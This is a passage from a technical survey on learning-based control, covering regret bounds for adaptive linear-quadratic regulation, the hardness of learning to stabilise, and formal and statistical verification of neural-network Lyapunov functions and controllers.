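with the sum running over the T steps. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost per step approaches the optimum. A diverging loop has exponentially growing regret, so a regret bound also limits divergence, but only loosely. With Q = 1, a regret of 10√T comes to 1,000 after 10,000 steps, which leaves room for an excursion to a state of about 32.

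Some regret is unavoidable because the learner has to depart from the optimal gain K\*, for instance by adding random noise of variance σ² to the input. Under K\* alone, the input is a fixed multiple of the state, so the learner cannot separate the effects of A and B or confirm that K\* is optimal.

Mania and colleagues work out how much noise to add. Over T steps, the noise itself costs about Tσ². The squared estimation error after t steps is about 1/(tσ²), and the excess cost of a certainty-equivalent gain is proportional to that square. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total is

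1/σ² + Tσ².

For T = 10,000, the best choice is σ² = 0.01, which gives a regret of 200. A variance ten times larger or smaller gives 1,010. In general, the best variance is 1/√T and the regret grows like √T. For a robust design whose guaranteed excess cost is proportional to the error itself, the same calculation gives T^(2/3), the rate Dean and colleagues proved in 2018.

### Optimism and lengthening epochs

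Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011), in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, proved the first regret bound for this problem, also about √T. Their learner builds a set of plants that contains the true one with high probability, picks the plant in that set with the lowest optimal cost, and applies that plant's optimal controller without adding noise. The cost is low if this optimistic guess is right; otherwise, the plant responds differently from the prediction, and the new data shrink the set.

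Finding the most favourable plant is a hard non-convex problem. *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* (Cohen, Koren and Mansour, 2019) replaces it with a convex one.

1. Run a known stabilising gain K₀ for a number of steps proportional to √T, apart from logarithms, to get a first estimate of A and B.
2. Re-estimate A and B by least squares, with a penalty for moving far from the first estimate.
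3. Form a confidence ellipsoid around the new estimate from a matrix V, which adds up the products zzᵀ of all past vectors z = (x, u).
4. Solve a semidefinite program that allows for the remaining uncertainty and never overestimates the optimal cost. Its solution gives the next gain.
5. Apply that gain until the determinant of V has doubled, then return to step 2.

The period between two redesigns is called an epoch. If the data arrive steadily, V grows in proportion to the time t and its determinant grows like tⁿ, where n is the number of states plus inputs. With one state and one input, the total elapsed time therefore grows by 41 per cent during each epoch, so a million steps need only about 40 redesigns.

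The theorem gives a regret of about √T with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes a linear plant with Gaussian noise, a fully measured state, known bounds on the plant and its optimal cost, and the gain K₀.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that optimism isn't necessary. Certainty equivalence with added noise does as well as any method can, provided that the learner keeps refining its estimates. They prove upper and lower bounds that match apart from logarithms, at

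√(d_u² d_x T),

where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of states. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, while doubling the number of states raises it by about 41 per cent. Their algorithm also needs a stabilising gain to start from.

### Keeping successive controllers compatible

All of these learners change their gain repeatedly, so the switching problem applies to them. *Online Linear Quadratic Control* (Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a condition that solves it, for a known plant whose costs change unpredictably. The 2019 algorithm uses the same condition for an unknown plant.

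A gain K is strongly stable, with constants κ ≥ 1 and 0 < γ ≤ 1, if ‖K‖ ≤ κ and

A + BK = H L H⁻¹, with ‖L‖ ≤ 1 − γ and ‖H‖‖H⁻¹‖ ≤ κ.

In the coordinates H⁻¹x, the undisturbed state shrinks by at least the factor 1 − γ at every step, and κ limits the transient growth in the original coordinates. Every stabilising gain satisfies this for some κ and γ. A sequence of gains needs common constants, common bounds on the matrices H, and one further condition:

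‖H(t+1)⁻¹ H(t)‖ ≤ 1 + γ/2.

Changing coordinates can then stretch the state by at most 1 + γ/2, which is less than the step takes away. Each step still leaves a net factor below 1 − γ/2, so

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κ e^(−γ(t−1)/2) ‖x(1)‖ + (2κ/γ) max ‖w‖.

This is the dwell-time calculation for a learner that makes small changes at every step. It excludes, for example, switching between the matrices S and T. The Lyapunov functions given earlier for S and T correspond to κ = 350 and γ of about 0.086, so an update may stretch the coordinates by at most 4.3 per cent, but switching from S to T and back stretches them by a factor of 350² in total.

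In the 2018 work, one algorithm meets the condition by adjusting its design in small gradient steps. Another switches controllers only about √T times and resets the state after each switch. The 2019 algorithm relies on its warm-up, which makes the first estimate so accurate that every later design is for nearly the same plant.

The starting gain K₀ therefore keeps the state small during the first measurements and also makes the later gains compatible. Cohen and colleagues consider access to K₀ a mild assumption, because engineers usually know how to reset a realistic system. That is reasonable for an aircraft with a conservative autopilot, but for an unfamiliar unstable plant, finding K₀ is the hardest part of the problem.

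### How far the state travels during learning

To see what happens without K₀, take the plant

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + b u(k) + w(k),

where w is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one. Suppose the learner knows the coefficient 1.2, and knows that b is either 0.1 or −0.1. The feedback u = −gx stabilises the plant for g between 2 and 22 if b is positive, and for g between −22 and −2 if b is negative. No gain works in both cases, so the learner has to find the sign.

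The controller applies inputs of size U with random signs and records x(k+1) − 1.2x(k), which equals b u(k) + w(k). After N steps, the standard error of its estimate of b is 1/(U√N). Getting the sign right about 98 per cent of the time requires a standard error of 0.05, which takes N = 400/U² steps. The third column of the table gives the root-mean-square state after those N steps, starting from zero. The last column gives the limit below which the state must stay for inputs of size U to be able to bring it back if there are no disturbances.

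| Input size U | Steps needed | Typical state by then | Recovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 7 × 10³¹ | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 130 million | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.2 | 10 |

If the actuator cannot deliver more than 5, the learner usually finds the right sign too late to use it. The most aggressive probing leads to the smallest excursion because it shortens the time the plant runs without useful feedback. On an unstable plant, Feldbaum's two aims therefore conflict less than they seem to, because small inputs are cautious only if the state is not already diverging.

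### An exponential cost at the start

*Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) takes this strategy to its extreme. Its learner starts without a stabilising gain and cannot restart the plant. It sends one large pulse through each input in turn, applies zero input for a few steps after each pulse, and estimates A and B from the responses. Each pulse is large enough that its response is much larger than the disturbances and whatever remains of earlier pulses. The learner then computes a strongly stable gain, uses it to bring the state back down, and switches to a low-regret algorithm.

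The learner obtains its gain in a few steps, but the pulses are enormous. For a plant with one state, one input and both coefficients of size one, their formula sets the first pulse at more than 10¹³ times the largest disturbance. The algorithm shows that stabilisation from scratch is possible in principle, but no real actuator could produce these pulses. Their paper leaves open whether a learner can achieve the same regret without exponentially large inputs.

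The start-up cost is at most 2^(L log L), up to constants in the exponent, where L is the sum of the plant's dimensions and the bounds on its size and controllability. Chen and Hazan also prove that for every learning algorithm, there is a plant on which the start-up cost is at least exponential in L, even without disturbances and with a separate input for every state.

The proof uses the plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), with each entry of the d × d matrix A drawn at random. If A were known, the controller could apply u = −Ax and bring the state to zero in one step. But it can only learn how A acts on directions it has already observed. The current state has a component outside those directions, and A's effect on that component is unpredictable, so the controller cannot choose an input in advance to cancel it. With high probability, the squared size of this component at least doubles at each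 of the first d/8 steps. For d = 800, this means the squared size of the state reaches at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, after 100 steps.

These plants are highly unstable. With Chen and Hazan's variance for the entries of A, the matrix stretches a typical vector by a factor of about 6.3 per step. The result therefore rules out an algorithm that keeps the loss small on every linear plant, but it doesn't show that stabilising a plant with one slowly growing mode requires a large loss.

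### When measurements carry too little information

In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) find that the number of measurements a learner needs can also be exponential. Their example is a chain of n states. The input enters at one end, and each link passes on a fraction μ < 1 of what it receives. The state at the far end neither grows nor decays by itself, but it accumulates noise, and the learner doesn't know the sign of the last link. This is the earlier scalar problem with b = ±μⁿ.

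The difficulty depends on the controllability index κ, the smallest number of steps in which the inputs can reach every state. (This κ is unrelated to the constant in strong stability.) For the chain, it equals n. If E limits the average squared input, finding a stabilising gain with probability at least 1 − δ requires at least

N ≥ (1/2E) (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ))

measurements. With μ = 0.5, E = 1 and δ = 0.05, a chain of 5 states needs at least 243 measurements, a chain of 10 needs about 249,000, and a chain of 20 needs about 2.6 × 10¹¹.

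The two lower bounds involve different dangers. In Chen and Hazan's plants, every state has its own input, so the controllability index is one and the learner can identify the plant from a modest number of measurements. But the state grows very large while the learner collects them. In the chain, the state only drifts, but the signal the learner needs is almost undetectable.

Tsiamis and colleagues also show that the number of measurements grows at most exponentially with κ, as long as no link is weaker than a known minimum. A plant with many states is therefore not necessarily hard to stabilise. If κ grows only logarithmically with n, the number of measurements grows at most polynomially with n.

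Regret can still be very large when the learner starts with a stabilising gain. For some plants, the regret of any learner is eventually at least √T multiplied by 2^((κ−1)/2)/(4√n). With n = 41 states and an index κ of 40, that factor is about 29,000. The example contains a chain of integrators, each adding up the output of the one before, so even a small probing input can add greatly to the regret. Simchowitz and Foster's rate shows how regret grows with T and the dimensions, but the constants that multiply it depend on the plant and can be exponentially large.

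In the chain, noise enters only at the far end, so the learner has to excite the other states itself. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilisation can still be hard when noise excites every state. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that it can, using a class of plants that are easy to identify but need exponentially many measurements to stabilise. The tolerable model error for these plants is exponentially small, so an estimate that is good by ordinary standards is not accurate enough for control.

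### Learning only the unstable part

A large plant with n states may have only a few growing modes, say m. If the plant runs without control, the other modes decay and the state soon moves almost entirely along the growing ones. In general, m + 1 successive noise-free states are then enough to determine how the growing modes evolve. The learner also has to find out how the inputs affect those modes, and the feedback must not destabilise the others. But control can begin after far fewer steps than if the learner had to identify all n modes, so the state has less time to grow.

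*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) shows that the training objective determines whether a learned model keeps the unstable part of the system's dynamics. The method trains an encoder, which compresses the state to a few numbers, and a model that predicts how those numbers evolve. The engineer designs a controller for this small model and applies it to the plant through the encoder.

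Many methods train the model to predict the next compressed state. An encoder can achieve zero error on that objective by discarding the unstable modes, because the model then doesn't have to predict them. Lutkus and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how many steps ahead the model has to predict. They instead require a decoder to reconstruct the full state over many steps, so discarding an unstable mode causes a growing error. For linear plants, they prove that the resulting controller stabilises the original system if the model has room for every mode that doesn't decay, the prediction horizon is long enough, and training finds a global minimum. Reconstructing only one step ahead is not enough, and in one of their examples no gain that stabilises the model also stabilises the plant.

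They tested both objectives on a simulated flexible arm with 40 states and a single unstable mode, using 2,000 two-second trajectories. The controller returned the arm upright from bends of up to 122 degrees with multi-step reconstruction, but the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds with prediction of the compressed state alone.

The method shrinks the model the controller needs, but it learns offline from 2,000 separate trajectories. It therefore doesn't solve the start-up problem for a learner that has one continuous run and can't restart the plant.

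### A race between learning and escape

For nonlinear plants, Siriya, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Adaptive Stabilisation of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, prove stability for certainty-equivalent control without requiring the plant to be stabilisable everywhere. They write the plant as

x(t+1) = f(x, u) + θᵀψ(x, u) + w,

where the engineer knows the functions f and ψ but not the parameters θ. At each step, the learner updates its estimate of θ by least squares, inserts the estimate into a family of controllers chosen in advance, and adds some random noise to the input.

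The controller family must keep the plant within some set of states, whatever the noise does, as long as the estimate of θ is within some fixed distance of the true value. That distance can be unknown. The states that the plant can reach from this set in one step, before noise is added, must lie in an informative region. In that region, the regressor ψ must have at least a minimum component in every direction with at least a minimum probability, whatever the current estimate is. This condition on ψ plays the role of persistent excitation, but an engineer can check it before operation because it depends only on known functions and noise distributions.

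The inputs must also stay bounded, and the state must not be able to grow exponentially. This last condition excludes exponentially unstable plants such as x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), for which losing stability during learning is most dangerous.

The proof then compares an upper bound on the time the estimate takes to come close enough to θ with a lower bound on the time the state takes to leave the set. If these bounds guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimate gets close enough first, then the estimate keeps the state in the set, where the data are informative enough to keep the estimate good. The estimation error then goes to zero.

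In Siriya and colleagues' example, the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) + w(t), and the input has no effect once |x| exceeds 3,000. The controller stabilised the plant in simulations starting from 0.5. The total input is at most 1 and the noise at most 0.07, so the state moves by no more than 0.17 per step and needs at least about 17,000 steps to reach 3,000, which leaves plenty of time to learn. They found that the times in their theorem were still much longer than the simulations, so the theorem is conservative even for this easy plant.

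If the whole state space is informative and the controller works everywhere when the estimate is good, the state cannot leave the region where learning and control work. The stability bound then holds for any starting state and any δ above zero. Siriya and colleagues apply this version to linear plants with limited inputs.

### High probability and certainty

Siriya and colleagues' result on staying in the set holds with probability 1 − δ for all times at once, so with δ = 0.01 at least 99 runs in 100 never leave it. Their bound on the size of the state holds with the same probability, but for each time separately. The state can therefore exceed the bound at any given moment with probability 0.01, and over a long run this might happen many times.

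Lowering the failure probability δ can loosen the bound only modestly if the assumptions are correct. The main term in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 bound contains the square of ln(T/δ). For a million steps, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies that square by 2.25. But the theorem doesn't cover what happens in the runs that fail.

A guarantee can hold in every run only if the uncertainty is bounded. Robust adaptive model predictive control starts from a bounded set that contains the true parameters and plans for every plant in it. This protects the plant from the first step onward, provided that the set and the disturbance bound are correct and a suitable plan exists. Siriya and colleagues do not assume such a set, but their method has some probability of failure. Chen and Hazan's identification phase works for every disturbance sequence within a known bound, but it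 uses enormous pulses.

Gaussian noise has no such bound, and with limited actuators it can make certainty impossible. In the earlier example of an actuator limited to inputs between −1 and 1, the region of attraction ended at 5. With Gaussian noise, every step has some chance of carrying the state far past 5. Given enough time, the state will leave the region and never return, even if the controller knows the plant exactly.

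## How are Lyapunov functions found and checked for neural-network controllers?

The Lyapunov equation applies only to linear loops, so researchers who use a neural network as the controller often train a second network to serve as V. In the work below, they know the plant's equations, and the controller is fixed after training. It is difficult to prove that the trained V decreases at every state in a region, because training visits only finitely many of those states.

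### Why samples are not enough

The controller u = −0.7x halves the state of the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) at each step. A neural network could implement this controller but add a bump to its output with four rectified linear units. Suppose the bump rises from zero at x = 0.53 to 0.275 at x = 0.54, stays level until 0.56 and returns to zero at 0.57. An engineer who tests V = x² at every multiple of 0.1 between −1 and 1 finds that V falls to a quarter of its value at each nonzero point. But on the level part of the bump the next state is 0.5x + 0.275, so a state that starts there converges to 0.55 instead of 0.

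The method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) alternates between a learner, which does the training, and a falsifier, which systematically searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions.

1. The learner adjusts V and the controller by gradient descent to reduce the "Lyapunov risk". This is the average of max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt) over the sampled states, plus V(0)².
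2. The falsifier searches the whole region for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
3. If it finds one, the state joins the training samples and the learner resumes. If it proves that none exists, the procedure stops.

The proof comes entirely from the falsifier. Chang and colleagues used dReal, a satisfiability solver for formulas over the real numbers. dReal can return a state that only nearly violates the conditions, but it never misses an actual violation. A false alarm does little harm because it only adds another training sample.

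For an inverted pendulum, with two state variables, they proved that the conditions hold out to a distance of 6 from the upright position. For a two-link arm with four state variables, the solver took about 760 times as long, even though it checked only out to a distance of 0.5. For that arm and a six-state model of a ducted fan, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in dReal, so those proofs establish a weaker claim. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, report errors and reproducibility problems with the method beyond two dimensions.

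Later researchers changed how the falsifier finds counterexamples during training. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), by Dai and colleagues, uses a mixed-integer solver. Yang and colleagues start from many random states and follow the gradient towards larger violations, which takes much less computation. This search can't prove that no violation exists, so they run a complete verifier once, after training.

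Counterexamples mainly help refine a controller that already nearly works. Chang and colleagues start from a linear-quadratic regulator for the linearised plant. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, first train the network to imitate such a regulator, then fit the Lyapunov function V to the resulting controller, and finally train both together.

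*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a theorem of Zubov's to find a starting point. The theorem concerns a function W that is zero at the target and reaches one exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. For example, the plant dx/dt = −x + x³ returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1, and W = x² works as the function. Along a trajectory, its derivative is −2x²(1 − W), which is negative inside the region, except at the target, and zero at the edge. A network trained to approximate W therefore gives a running estimate of the region, and the method draws training states both from inside that estimate and from where W is close to one. Uniform sampling would rarely land inside the region. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training box.

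### Checking every state in a region

The simplest way to extend a test from samples to a whole region is to bound how fast the tested quantity can change. Let D(x) be the change in V over one step from x, and suppose D varies by at most L per unit of distance. If D is below −Lr at a grid point, it is negative everywhere within r of that point. Training methods such as spectral normalisation help keep L small. In the example with the bump, L is about 31. A grid with spacing 0.1 has r = 0.05, so D would have to be below −1.55 at every grid point. At x = 0.5 it is only −0.19, so the loop correctly fails the test.

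The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the table, each variable runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| State variables | Grid points | Greatest distance to a grid point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 441 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 86 million | 0.12 |
| 12 | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.17 |

At a billion checks per second, the grid in 12 dimensions would take 85 days to check. It would also need a larger margin at each point, because the points are farther from the states between them. Restoring the distance of 0.07 would take 50 points per variable, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ in total, and checking them would take about 7,700 years.

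Satisfiability solvers such as dReal avoid a fixed grid and accept almost any formula, but the problem is NP-hard and they slow down quickly as the networks and the plant get more complicated. Mixed-integer programming uses the fact that a rectified linear unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged, a choice that a variable restricted to 0 or 1 encodes exactly. The engineer divides the region into cells, and the solver calculates an upper bound on D in each. A cell passes if its bound is negative. If 50 units could be on or off within a cell, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, although the solver can usually rule out most of them in groups. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also have to replace the plant's nonlinear equations with linear upper and lower bounds in each cell, which makes the test more conservative.

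Bound propagation applies the same idea to every operation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the leading tool of this kind works. Between −1 and 1, the output of a rectified linear unit lies between the lines 0 and (x + 1)/2. The upper line is wrong by 0.5 at x = 0, but if the verifier splits the interval there, straight lines describe both halves exactly. The verifier works back from the output to the input, combining such lines into one linear lower bound on the whole expression. The lowest value of that bound over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. If it is positive, the box passes. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in two and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

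Keeping these bounds as functions of the state matters because the decrease condition subtracts two closely related quantities. For example, if x is between 1 and 2, then x − 0.5x is at least 0.5. Treating the two terms as independent intervals guarantees only that the difference is at least 1 − 1 = 0, which isn't enough to prove a strict decrease.

Yang and colleagues compared bound propagation with an earlier mixed-integer verifier on the same trained networks. The mixed-integer method was slightly faster for a pendulum, but bound propagation was faster for the two larger systems. It took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart and pole with four state variables, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a six-state aircraft model. A formal guarantee also depends on the verifier's code as well as on the mathematics. Yang and colleagues found that the earlier code had skipped parts of the aircraft's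 region, and that the corrected version could not complete the proof.

Splitting boxes still takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, since halving every side of a 12-dimensional box produces 4,096 smaller ones. To train networks that need fewer splits, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) puts the verifier's bounds into the training objective. Li and colleagues report in their 2026 tutorial that, for a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, verification was five times faster after this training than after training on counterexamples.

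### Making V positive by construction

Some network structures make V positive away from the target for any weights. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary network, R is a trained matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The term with φ is never negative, and the other term is zero only at the target.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli also test a structure called a PLNet, V = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖². The network G changes the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν, whatever its weights, which gives

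½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

With these two-sided bounds, a decrease in V implies exponential stability. They also restrict the shape of V, because the farthest point of a level set can be at most ν/μ times as far from the target as the nearest. The Lyapunov function given earlier for the matrix S, (350x₁)² + x₂², would need ν/μ to be at least 350. The square in V also makes the mixed-integer problem quadratic, which generally makes it slower to solve.

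*PolarNet* (2026) structures V so that its gradient is zero only at the target. In continuous time dV/dt = ∇V · f, so V cannot be strictly decreasing at any point where its gradient is zero.

Building in positivity removes the easier of the two checks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verifies the two conditions separately. In one test on a SCARA arm, a common type of factory robot, checking positivity took about two minutes and checking the decrease condition took more than 12 hours.

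### The neighbourhood of the target

The change in V is zero at the target and almost zero nearby. If the loop halves the state at each step, V = x² falls by 0.75x² per step, so a verifier whose bounds are off by one millionth cannot confirm the decrease when |x| is below about 0.0012. Splitting the region into smaller boxes doesn't remove the problem, because some box always contains the target. Verifiers usually exclude a small set around the target from the check.

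This weakens the guarantee because the state could settle anywhere in the excluded set. Ledesma Martin and Pauli call the result practical stability, which is a form of ultimate boundedness. Chang and colleagues exclude every state with ‖x‖² below ε. They call these states physically insignificant, but ε is 0.04 for the pendulum, which excludes everything within 0.2 of the upright position, or about 11 degrees when the pendulum is not moving.

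The shape of the excluded set also matters. A state that enters an excluded ball might leave it, because the check doesn't cover the ball's interior. Li and colleagues (2025) instead exclude a sublevel set, V ≤ c₁. In continuous time, no trajectory can leave this set because V decreases everywhere just outside it.

An engineer can often recover full convergence with a second proof. If the closed loop is differentiable at the target and its linearisation is stable, the Lyapunov equation gives a quadratic Lyapunov function that is valid in some neighbourhood of the target. A bound on the neglected nonlinear terms gives the size of that neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood contains the whole excluded set, and trajectories cannot leave that set while they converge, the two proofs together establish convergence to the target.

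### From a checked box to a region of attraction

A verifier can prove that V falls at every state in a box without proving that those states return to the target. Suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the box runs from −1 to 1 in both variables. A step from (0, 0.9) to (8, 0.1) lowers V from 81 to 65 but takes the state outside the box, where the verifier has not checked that V falls. A state that starts in a sublevel set of V inside the box cannot leave that set, but the largest such set, the ellipse V < 1, fills only 8 per cent of the box.

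A trained V can also be low outside the box, so a discrete-time loop might jump from this sublevel set to another place where V is low. Ledesma Martin and Pauli prevent this by finding a larger box that contains every state reachable in one step. They then choose a level below the smallest value of V in the space between the two boxes.

Yang and colleagues get a larger region from the same box. They choose a level ρ and verify that every state in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

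- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the claimed region.
- V falls by the required factor, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, and it may extend along the box's edges. In one of their examples, the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) with two state variables, the controller is u = −x, and V is the squared distance from the origin. The older method certifies a disc that covers 79 per cent of the square, while the new one certifies the whole square. The ball that the older method certifies would fill 8 per cent of the box with six state variables and 0.03 per cent with 12.

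The new condition also makes training easier, because V no longer has to decrease at states that the controller can't bring back. For the planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues always found violations when they required V to decrease over the whole box. With the new condition, they obtained a controller they could verify.

### How large a system researchers can verify

Yang and colleagues also produced what they describe as the first formal certificates for neural controllers that do not measure the full state. Such a controller needs an observer, here another network, to estimate the state. Verification must cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables.

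| System | What the controller measures | Variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The angle-only pendulum's motor could supply only a third of gravity's maximum torque, so it could not push the pendulum directly upright from every angle. The lidar quadrotor had to cruise at a constant height.

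Work since then has enlarged the verified regions more than it has increased the number of variables. Li and colleagues' 2025 controllers, which measure the full state, have regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times as large by volume as those from earlier methods. Volume ratios grow quickly with dimension. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times longer in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. On the systems they could formally verify, verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. Ledesma Martin and Pauli work with a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, each with two state variables, both measured. They enlarge the certified region by verifying one surrounding ring after another, without retraining.

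Verification is already slow for the SCARA arm. The study that checked its two conditions separately reports two sets of verification times, and even in the faster set, the decrease condition took 5 to 10 hours, depending on a design parameter. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit of exact verification at six to twelve states. An ordinary seven-joint robot arm has 14, counting an angle and a velocity for each joint. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) leaves high-dimensional systems, and verification fast enough for online use, to future work.

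Researchers sometimes simplify the plant to make a proof possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov benchmark that replaces the planar quadrotor's equations with a small learned network, so the verifier only has to handle rectified linear units. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies only to the learned network and does not cover the quadrotor.

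### What a statistical guarantee covers

When a system is too large to verify, an engineer can still estimate how often the conditions fail. If V falls at all of N states drawn independently at random, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of states where it does not fall is at most about ln(1/δ)/N. For example, 300 samples without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that this share is at most 1 per cent. The calculation is the same for two state variables as for 200.

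The controller with the bump satisfies this claim, even though about one starting state in a hundred gets stuck at 0.55. V does not decrease on about 0.5 per cent of the interval from −1 to 1, and 300 random samples all miss that part about one time in five.

The share of starting states from which the controller fails can be much larger than the share of states where V does not decrease. If the loop shrank the state by only 1 per cent at each step, every trajectory starting above 0.55 would pass through the band between 0.5445 and 0.55. That band covers less than 0.3 per cent of the interval, but 22 per cent of all trajectories start above it, and a fault there could trap nearly all of them.

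The claim also depends on how the engineer draws the samples. In a 12-dimensional box, an average of only one uniform sample in 4,096 has every variable in the middle half of its range. A test with 300 samples would probably include none of these central states, although a working controller keeps the system there most of the time.

The samples must also be new, because V's success on samples it was trained on is little evidence about other states. A valid bound from training data has to hold for every function that training might have produced, so it is usually looser than the simple formula. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) gives a bound of this general kind, called probably approximately correct, for a V that is positive by construction. It applies the method to a seven-joint arm, for which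 V depends on more than 35 variables. *SCORE* (2026) instead uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to certify regions of attraction.

A low violation rate during training is weaker evidence. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends its first training stage when fewer than 1 per cent of its searches find a counterexample and the set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. This is a sensible stopping rule, but the Lyapunov condition is known to fail at the remaining counterexamples.

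Engineers can also simulate whole trajectories from random starting states and count how many return to the target, which measures the success rate directly without needing V. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most one start in a million fails, they need about three million runs with no failures, and the claim covers only the simulator, distribution of starting states and run length they used.

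## Does a stability certificate survive an update of the model?

The certificates in the previous section cover a known plant and a controller that stays fixed after training. A controller that learns online replaces its model while it runs, and usually redesigns its control law using the new model. The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues focuses on offline learning and mostly leaves this case out.

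A certificate computed on a model f̂ shows that a Lyapunov function V decreases along x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), π(x(k))). An update replaces f̂, and the redesign that follows replaces the controller π. If only the model changes, the real closed loop stays the same, and the new data can at most show that the old proof relied on a wrong model. If the controller changes too, the old proof does not cover the new closed loop.

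Engineers can deal with this by proving stability in advance for every model the learner might adopt, proving it again after each update, or letting the model change freely and blocking any action that would stop V from decreasing.

### One certificate for a set of models

Suppose an engineer controls the scalar plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) and knows only that a lies between 0.9 and 1.5. Under u = −kx, the function V = x² decreases for every such a if the gain k is strictly between 0.5 and 1.9. Because the same V works for all these gains, it keeps decreasing however often the learner changes k within that range. The certainty-equivalent gain k = â stays in the range if the learner keeps its estimate â between 0.9 and 1.5.

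Better data let the learner choose from a wider range of gains. If measurements narrow a to between 1.1 and 1.3, any gain between 0.3 and 2.1 is allowed. But the initial range of a has to be narrower than 2, because no single gain works for every value in a wider range.

The set of models must also never grow. A new estimate with a wider error bar could readmit models that earlier data had excluded, and a gain that passed the stability check before the update might then fail it. The learner prevents this by keeping only the intersection of all the ranges it has computed.

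For a nonlinear plant, the unknown is a function, so the learner needs an error bound at every state and input. Gaussian-process regression can supply one. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The engineer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which gives the covariance between the values at z and z′. A typical kernel is large for nearby inputs and almost zero for distant ones. After measurements y with noise variance s², the prediction at a new input z and its variance are

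μ(z) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k.

The matrix K holds the kernel values between pairs of measured inputs, and the vector k holds those between each measured input and z. With the kernel exp(−(z − z′)²/2), a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a single measurement, σ is 0.10 at the measured input and 0.80 one unit away. Three units away it is 1.00, as it was before the measurement.

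### Learning inside a certified region

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use such a model to enlarge a certified region during operation. They write the plant as

x(t+1) = f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is a known model from physics and g is the unknown error that the Gaussian process learns. Noise affects the measurements but not the plant. The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function V, a starting controller that stabilises a small set around the target, and limits on how steeply f, V and the controller can change.

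The central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)‖ ≤ βₙσₙ(x, u)

for every state, every input and every number of measurements n. The factor βₙ scales the model's standard deviation into a bound on its error. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, its value at the next state is then at most

Uₙ(x, u) = V(μₙ(x, u)) + L_V βₙσₙ(x, u).

The method checks this on a grid and extends the result to the whole region by limiting slopes, as in the previous section. If every state is within distance τ of a grid point, the required margin is Lτ:

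Uₙ(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Lτ, with L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V,

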